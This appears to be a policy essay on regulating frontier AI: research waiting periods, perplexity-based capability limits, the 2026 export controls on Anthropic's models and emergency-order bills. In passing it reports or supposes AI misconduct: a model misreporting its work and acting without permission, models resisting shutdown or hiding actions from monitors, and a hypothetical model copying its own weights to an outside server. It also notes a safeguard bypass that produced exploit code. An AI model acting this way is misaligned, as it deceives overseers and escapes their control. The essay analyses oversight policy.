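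This argument is convincing when a company withholds a model because the model behaves badly. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for misreporting its own work and going ahead without permission, and both faults would be worse in a model that edits training code. The argument is less convincing when the concern is misuse by other people. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding software flaws. An obedient model with that skill would be dangerous if criminals used it, but much less so if only vetted engineers did. A company could also be good at spotting sabotage by a model but bad at seeing through a person's disguised request, so the problems of internal use and public release overlap only partly.

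Patel partly allows for this by letting a company use a Mythos model for its own AI research once Fable, the counterpart Anthropic sells to the public, has been out long enough. But the public would be testing a version with safeguards, while staff might use one without them. The law would have to require that both versions come from the same underlying training, and outside evaluators would still need access to the internal version.

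Real use finds faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, during which staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. This supports a waiting period in which people use the model for ordinary work. It doesn't show that the users have to be members of the public, since employees found these failures.

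The amendment has a worse side effect. If a company can't use a model for research until 90 days after its release, every week spent improving the filters also delays the research, so the company has more reason to decide that the filters are good enough. Anthropic has recently paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Under Patel's rule, that pause would also keep those models out of AI research, and Anthropic would have a strong motive to end it early. Having an outside body approve the safeguards before the 90 days begin would remove much of the temptation. Engineers at rival companies could also use a newly released model to build their own next model from the first day. A refusal built into the model would stop some of them, but users regularly get round refusals. The legal ban should therefore cover every frontier developer's use of the model,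 whoever trained it.

### Common limits on capability

A waiting period ends on a fixed date even if nobody has learned much about the model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, instead proposed that developers commit not to go beyond a certain level of capability until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

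Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text or code it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%.

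| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared around this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The scores and abilities come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki says that nobody could have known in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels, and that OpenAI may not be testing for whatever comes next. Anyone choosing a limit would therefore not know which abilities lie beyond it, which is an argument for setting the first limit fairly close to the present frontier.

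A limit on capability avoids the question of whether a model "helped" to build its successor. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki says perplexity could serve as a benchmark "regardless of the degree of automation". But the measure has serious gaps, including several that Pachocki lists: developers use different test data, nobody knows the lowest possible score, and step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without changing its score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In that time OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from training after pre-training. A perplexity limit that GPT-4 had met would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

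Companies also split text into tokens differently, which changes the scores. A government agency could fix part of the problem by testing every model on the same secret text and dividing each total by the number of characters instead of tokens. It would still need a second measure for skills that come from later training.

The proposal sets no initial limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. These omissions matter more than the flaws in the metric, because without these details a company could declare the milestone met when the limit became inconvenient. A voluntary agreement may also face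 legal obstacles. Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. A limit set by statute wouldn't depend on competitors agreeing to slow down.

### What counts as helping

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. Its examples show how hard it would be to apply a ban on "enhancing" future models. An employee of a frontier company was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than one person could write. Companies use models on a huge scale to grade answers and filter training data. They also use them to trace software faults during breakdowns, which speeds up research indirectly. A ban on all these uses would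 stop ordinary engineering, but a ban only on AI building its successor fully autonomously would still allow the employee to generate the thousand environments.

In 2024, scientists called for a different rule, that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan, Cundy and colleagues (2025) found in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear.

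A list of banned tasks would be easier to apply. During the wait, a model could not write or change training code, create or grade training data, or design and analyse experiments meant to make models more capable. It could still do unrelated work, such as answering email or fixing the payroll system. The exemption for safety work would be a weakness, because fixing a flawed training environment can make the next model both better behaved and more skilled. One solution is to allow the safety research but keep any data or code the model produces out of the next training run until the wait ends.

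A company could also copy a new model's abilities into an exempt one. Suppose Model B has just finished training and has to wait. The company could have B write a million worked solutions, train the older Model A on them, and use A to work on Model C. This technique, called distillation, could give A much of B's ability, so the rule should apply B's waiting period to any model trained on B's output. The ban should also cover copies of a model saved partway through training, which a company might otherwise use before the waiting period starts. Because a company might improve its models in steps too small to count as "significantly" more capable, each new model should be compared with the last one that completed a wait.

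However a waiting period is worded, it cannot stop people from learning from the model. Pachocki says that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and he expects AI to find a great many of them, perhaps as soon as 2027. A researcher using a model on an exempt safety project during its waiting period might learn one of these ideas and add it to the next training run by hand. A waiting period would therefore limit the amount of AI labour more than the spread of ideas.

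### Detecting a breach

Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it is keeping to its 14-day wait, and that the company itself decides what counts as exempt safety work. Amodei's essay says an evaluator could judge what is exempt, but according to Tech Trenches it doesn't say that anyone will check the wait, log which jobs used the new model, or publish the log. Amodei would require every frontier company to have evaluators with employee-like access, but thezvi finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the access companies have given so far falls short of that promise, because they have intellectual property to protect.

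The law could require a developer to tell the regulator when a training run ends, keep the new model off the computers it uses for capability research, and log every job the model does. An inspector could then check a random sample of the jobs. Suppose staff run 100,000 jobs with the new model and 200 of them break the rule. If the inspector reads 1,000 at random, the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − 0.998^1,000, or about 86%. This estimate assumes that the company logs every job and that the inspector recognises forbidden ones. A determined company could run unlogged jobs on a second copy of the model, but several people would have to keep quiet about it.

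Patel's amendment is easier to police in one respect, because anyone can see when a model went on sale and count 90 days. Only an insider, however, can confirm that the model on sale is the same as the internal one.

### Rivals at home and abroad

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules in order to slow everyone else. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that firms with large legal teams will write the rules and shut others out. Tech Trenches points out that testing, resident evaluators and a waiting period are overheads that a company that has just held an $81 billion share offering can easily afford. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes a claim that Anthropic's sample legislation would cover models trained with 10^25 operations, about 1% of what today's frontier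 models use. If that is accurate, the bill would reach well beyond the companies Amodei says the rules are for.

Whether the wait favours the leading company depends on how the law defines "significantly greater capabilities". If the law covers only models better than every other company's, the leader waits while the others catch up. If it covers any model better than the developer's own last one, every company waits and the current ranking stays roughly the same. A legislature worried about entrenching the leaders should choose the first definition, because it would slow development at the front of the field, where the unknown hazards are, and would not restrict smaller companies until they reached that point. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a good reason to read its draft closely, but it does not justify rejecting a rule that would bind Anthropic first.

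The objection about foreign developers is more serious. An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and Hot Air notes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, which is 1.5 to three generations at three generations a year. If a wait cut the American rate to 1.7 generations a year while Chinese companies kept up three, the lead would be gone in about 14 to 28 months. If the American rate fell only to 2.6, the lead would last almost four years or more. The strength of the rule and the amount of lead lost both depend on f, so a wait that hardly slowed American companies would also reduce their lead very little.

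These calculations probably overstate how fast the American lead would shrink, because they assume that Chinese companies can match the American pace without copying American models. Amodei would also tighten export controls, and thezvi reports support for three bills that would do so. Chinese officials have also shown concern in the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns of a self-accelerating trend towards RSI. But a foreign ministry spokesman answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering". The agency could be allowed to shorten the wait if a foreign developer came close, but promising in advance to do so would encourage companies to exaggerate the threat.

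### What the experts disagree about

The case for a wait is strongest if AI research is about to accelerate out of control, but experts disagree on whether it is. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants often talked past each other because they were picturing different processes. Their report describes four of them.

| Picture | What happens as AI does more of the research | What a waiting period would achieve |
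|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each model speeds up the next until people barely take part | A great deal, since it delays every speed-up |
| Fizzle | Automation rises, but further gains get too hard to find | Little, because progress slows anyway |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks resist automation and hold back the rest | Little, unless the bottleneck breaks |
| Expanding pie | People keep finding new work that AI can't yet do | Some slowing, though people are still in charge |

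The third picture takes its name from a rule in computing. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k). For example, if AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research runs about 3.6 times as fast as it would without AI. If a new model doubles the speed of that 80%, research still runs only about 4.2 times as fast as it would without AI, because people do the other 20% at the old speed. The older model is therefore about 86% as good for research as the new one, and a 90-day wait hardly matters. In the explosion picture, f falls towards 0.5 or below with each generation, and the wait matters a lot.

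Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the dispute, because each side can explain away contrary evidence. If models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics see a general weakness, while believers in fast progress blame poor software that someone will soon fix. If models take over more tasks, one side expects faster automation and the other expects the easy tasks to run out. The workshop produced no strong policy recommendations, but participants agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for.

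The evidence since then is mixed. METR estimates that around 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up came from the company's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches. OpenAI's pre-training scores also improved much faster in 2026, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and more computing power, and only partly to automation. The two findings are compatible, since METR measured performance on tests and OpenAI measured prediction, but each alone would give a legislator a very different impression.

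The workshop report recommends several indicators that companies could supply now, including the gap between internal and public models, how much computing a company needs to reach a given training score, and researchers' impressions. It also suggests tracking how quickly models advance through research tasks, from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas and setting strategy. Progress on the most advanced tasks would be the most informative, but the participants knew of no tests for them and feared that evidence would appear only shortly before full automation.

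To decide how long a wait should be, a regulator needs to know f, how much faster research goes with the newest model than with the one before. The same number determines how much harm a wait could prevent in the break-even formula. A company could measure f by randomly assigning staff to do comparable research tasks with either the new model or the old one, and keeping the results out of the next training run. Self-reports would be unreliable, since programmers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed. If the new model made research 10% faster, the regulator could leave the wait at 60 days. If it doubled the speed, the regulator would have good grounds for a much longer wait, without having to settle the experts' argument about whether an explosion was coming.

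## Emergency orders against a model that has not been released

A waiting period would apply to every new model that met its terms, but a government may also need to stop one particular model at short notice because it learns something alarming from an inspector, an incident report or an employee. US law has no power designed for this. When the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it used export controls. Within six weeks, members of Congress had introduced two bills that would create an emergency power.

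### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on public sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about this. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, and Dario Amodei refused.

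At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

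Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials have mostly sent these letters about chip sales to particular buyers in China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement that covers every foreign person "without precedent".

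Lawyers also doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. The rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but a remote user gets answers without ever seeing the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls Commerce's position a considerable stretch. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the authority was plausible, and clearest for the weights. A control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. Export controls are therefore a poor tool against an unreleased model, since American staff could keep using it and agents already running could continue.

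### What the government disclosed

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. He didn't explain which military uses the models made possible. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly gave a different reason, saying that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable.

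Anthropic replied with test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the Amazon team had asked the model ordinary defensive questions. Anthropic's results aren't conclusive because it ran the tests itself, but outsiders had no government tests to compare them with.

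On 18 June two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked about the order's factual basis, who had tested the model, whether rival models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been able to fix the fault first, and what would get the controls lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency process for controlling emerging technology. A month later Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

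Legion LegalTech, a firm that used Fable 5 and had developers in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the government's authority and threatened the firm's existence. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. It had already let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again.

The terms of the withdrawal were much milder than the government's first demand. White House officials had told WIRED that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. Instead, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. DW reports that the company agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively. Lutnick wrote that the department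 "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic broke its commitments.

The government also limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without an order. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the treatment of Anthropic made such requests hard to refuse. That seems right. A company that agrees to a request also has no order to challenge in court.

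On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified account of its policy. MeriTalk quotes their warning that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models. They wanted Congress to set the rules by statute.

People disagreed about whether the danger from Fable 5 was real, even though it had many users, including a large investor in Anthropic that tested it, and there were rival models to compare it with. If Lutnick had issued a similar order against an unreleased model, no customer would have noticed it go offline, and probably nobody outside the company would have had grounds to sue.

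### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, who signed the House letter, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan five weeks later. Section 8 of the bill's July text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The order could cover all of these activities or only some, such as use by certain people, for certain purposes, or without certain safeguards.

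The Secretary would have to find that the work presents an imminent catastrophic risk and set out the facts and reasons in writing. If the department had published methods for judging such risks, it would also have to apply them to the model and attach the results. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement.

A provisional order comes first and needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but can skip these steps by explaining in writing why there isn't time. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. In it, the Secretary must specify what the developer has to do, the deadline, and what would end the restriction. The House members had asked Lutnick for similar information.

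| Day | What happens under section 8 |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order |
| 3 | Last day for the Secretary to send Congress the order and its basis |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Latest decision on a request made on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

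The provisional order lapses seven days after the decision on the hearing, so an early decision shortens the timetable. A final order requires the full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on the facts at that point. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets its conditions or the risk has passed, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days.

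At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Section 8 doesn't define the phrase, but federal procurement rules on suspending contractors define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened, a much lower standard than proof. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer.

Only the federal district court in Washington can review an order, and only after the Secretary has made it final. The judge then asks whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, the usual test for agency decisions. If a provisional order lapses and no final order follows, no court reviews it. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the bill, is unconstitutional. A company's claim that the Secretary was punishing it for its politics might not fit that exception.

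The June controls lasted 18 days, so Lutnick could have imposed a similar suspension under section 8 without any judge ruling on it. He would have had to claim a catastrophic risk, tell Congress why within three days, and show Anthropic the evidence at a hearing if it asked for one. These requirements make the government explain its orders better, but they do less to stop a bad order during its first weeks. The public might not learn of such an order, because the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

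Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation for each day it continued. Anyone who wilfully broke one could face a $1 million fine and up to ten years in prison. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs, so a company could not move a suspended model's abilities into a new one.

A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes section 8 as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill applies that limit to the President too. But the limit applies only when the government gives that reason. Lutnick's stated reason in June was foreign military use, and a later Secretary could cite the same concern and argue that section 8 didn't apply. Congress could prevent this by extending the limit to any order that suspends a model on safety or security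 grounds.

### Two other designs

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. The bill would let Commerce ask for a suspension, but only a federal judge in Washington could order one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Registered evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to Commerce. No other federal body could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

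Anthropic's draft is consistent with its complaint in June, when it supported a power to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Requiring a judge to approve a suspension beforehand protects against politics better than holding a hearing afterwards. But a judge will want evidence, and for an unreleased model the company would hold most of it. The draft's list of dangers is also shorter than the one Amodei proposed in June, which included autonomous self-improvement.

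The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue emergency orders. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop their systems. After a "covered incident", the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown, and the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but asking the Secretary to reconsider wouldn't suspend the order. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

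A covered incident includes a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. These thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's. The bill allows an order only after an incident has occurred outside structured testing, although the announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not apply to the incident that came just before it.

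| Power | Who decides | What they must establish | Does it cover a model used only in-house? | When a court can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export controls | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable risk of foreign military-intelligence use | Only access by foreign nationals | On a lawsuit; a customer sued after 11 days |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | After a final order |
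| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of a listed catastrophe | Apparently yes | Before any suspension |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has happened | No | Soon after the order |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The table supports that ranking for a secret model, because that bill's section 8 lets officials act first. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the sponsors' June draft of the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The July bill overrides fewer.

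### When is a catastrophe imminent?

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster could be months away. A model that can already attack power grids and has an open internet connection might qualify even if nobody expects an attack this week. Another clause supports this reading by letting the Secretary skip notice only if the risk is too imminent to allow it, which implies that some imminent risks leave time for notice. A developer's lawyers would reply that "imminent" ordinarily means about to happen. If the drafters intend the broader meaning, they should say so, because the whole power depends on what "imminent" means.

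Even on the broader reading, officials have to know what an unreleased model can do and what it can access, and the developer holds that information. OpenAI found that its models were linked to the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had stopped it, so an official waiting for OpenAI's report would have learned of the link too late to intervene. If a model hid its intentions from its developer, officials would have even less warning.

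The FRONTIER Act requires its verifiers to refer imminent risks to the Secretary within 72 hours. But *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that this duty covers about five companies. At other companies, nobody has to pass a warning on to the Secretary, and the Secretary never has to act on a warning from any company. The commentary also finds that the bill gives officials no power to subpoena documents. Officials could use Section 8 to stop a model they already understand, but it gives them little help in finding out about a model in the first place.

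Critics also object that the required harm is too large. Mother Jones (2026) points out that under Anthropic's draft, the government couldn't block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that the draft doesn't list AI-powered fraud. The FRONTIER Act counts theft by deception if a model commits it without meaningful human oversight, but the damage has to come from a single incident. If a model stole $5,000 from each of 500,000 people, the loss would be $2.5 billion, yet a developer could argue that these were 500,000 separate incidents. High thresholds make sense for shutting a model down completely but are harder to defend for cutting off its access to bank accounts.

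A looser test could also make it easier to restrict a company for political reasons. In June, Commerce had to claim only an unacceptable risk of foreign military use, and it acted against a company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber skills, and notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. This doesn't prove a political motive, but the lack of a published standard made one difficult to rule out. The Center for American Progress imagines a president restricting one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family has invested. The center would allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

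Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, proposes a way to avoid this choice. It supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Under the July text, a verifier that withdrew its approval would have seven days to report this, and the developer would then have 21 days to tell the Under Secretary what it had done or planned to do. Unless regulations added more, a developer could submit an inadequate plan on time and face an emergency order only if the risk became imminent.

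Another early tool is review before release. The American AI Security Act, a House bill from November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to examine a model before its first release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If a company never released its model, the review period would not begin.

A better design would match the evidence required to the severity of the order. Section 8 allows narrow orders but requires an imminent catastrophic risk for every order, whether it shuts a model down or removes one network connection. Congress could keep that test for suspensions but require only reasonable grounds to suspect a serious danger when the Secretary orders a developer to preserve its logs, admit an inspector and isolate a model for up to 14 days. An official could still misuse the weaker power to harass a company.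 But disconnecting a model from the internet for two weeks would do little to help a rival, and section 8's ban on repeating a provisional order without materially different facts could apply to these orders too.

### An order based on one whistleblower

Suppose the FRONTIER Act has passed in its July form. A developer has spent $3 billion on AI and earned $200 million, so it counts as large but has no licensed verifier. One of its engineers tells Commerce that an unreleased model twice copied part of its own weights to an outside server last week. Managers attributed this to a testing error, and 40 copies of the model are still running with the same permissions. The engineer gives dates and a server address but has no documents. The company hasn't reported an incident.

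Officials would struggle to check this. They can order an extra assessment only of the very largest developers, and they can't subpoena the logs. The firm that hosts the server might confirm that large files arrived on those dates, but not what was in them. The engineer described a loss of control, which the company should have reported, but not how it could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would need evidence of what the model can do, such as a quarterly summary in which the company described the model's strong hacking skills.

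Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster and that an order would prevent half the damage. The order's expected benefit would then be $250 million. Isolating the model for 45 days might cost the company $100 million, while stopping all work on it might cost $2 billion, so only isolation would be worthwhile. If the copying were confirmed from the logs and the estimated chance of disaster rose to 10%, the expected benefit would be $2.5 billion, enough to justify the full stop as well.

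The Secretary could therefore issue a provisional order that lets the company run the model only on machines with no outside connection, and only while it keeps full logs and shows them to a Commerce expert. The bill lets an order depend on specified safeguards, so requiring the logs might partly make up for the missing subpoena power. The company could argue that this requirement amounts to a search without a warrant, so the Secretary would be wise to get a warrant too. A short notice period would probably do more good than harm, because the company could cut the connection at once, though it would also have time to alter its records.

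A firsthand account with dates and a server address might count as adequate evidence for the isolation order, especially if the hosting firm confirmed the transfers, but it would be weak support for a complete shutdown. A judge might well refuse to grant a suspension under Anthropic's draft until someone had seen the logs. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't apply because the company has never offered the model to anyone.

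A hearing could expose the engineer. If the company requests one, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order, including the engineer's report. Managers could probably work out who wrote it from the dates and the server address. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection, although the sponsors' June draft included it. Congress could restore it and let an independent hearing officer read the report privately while the company received a summary. The summary would need enough detail for the company to answer the accusation, so some risk of exposure would remain.

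What happened next would probably depend on the logs. If they showed that the model had copied its weights, the Secretary could cite them in a final order instead of relying on the engineer. If they showed that an employee had authorised a backup, the Secretary would have to lift the order and couldn't issue another on the same facts. If the company had kept no logs for those two days, the Secretary would have to decide whether to extend the isolation for 90 days while still relying mostly on the engineer's word. A law that required logs and counted missing ones against the company would make that decision much easier.
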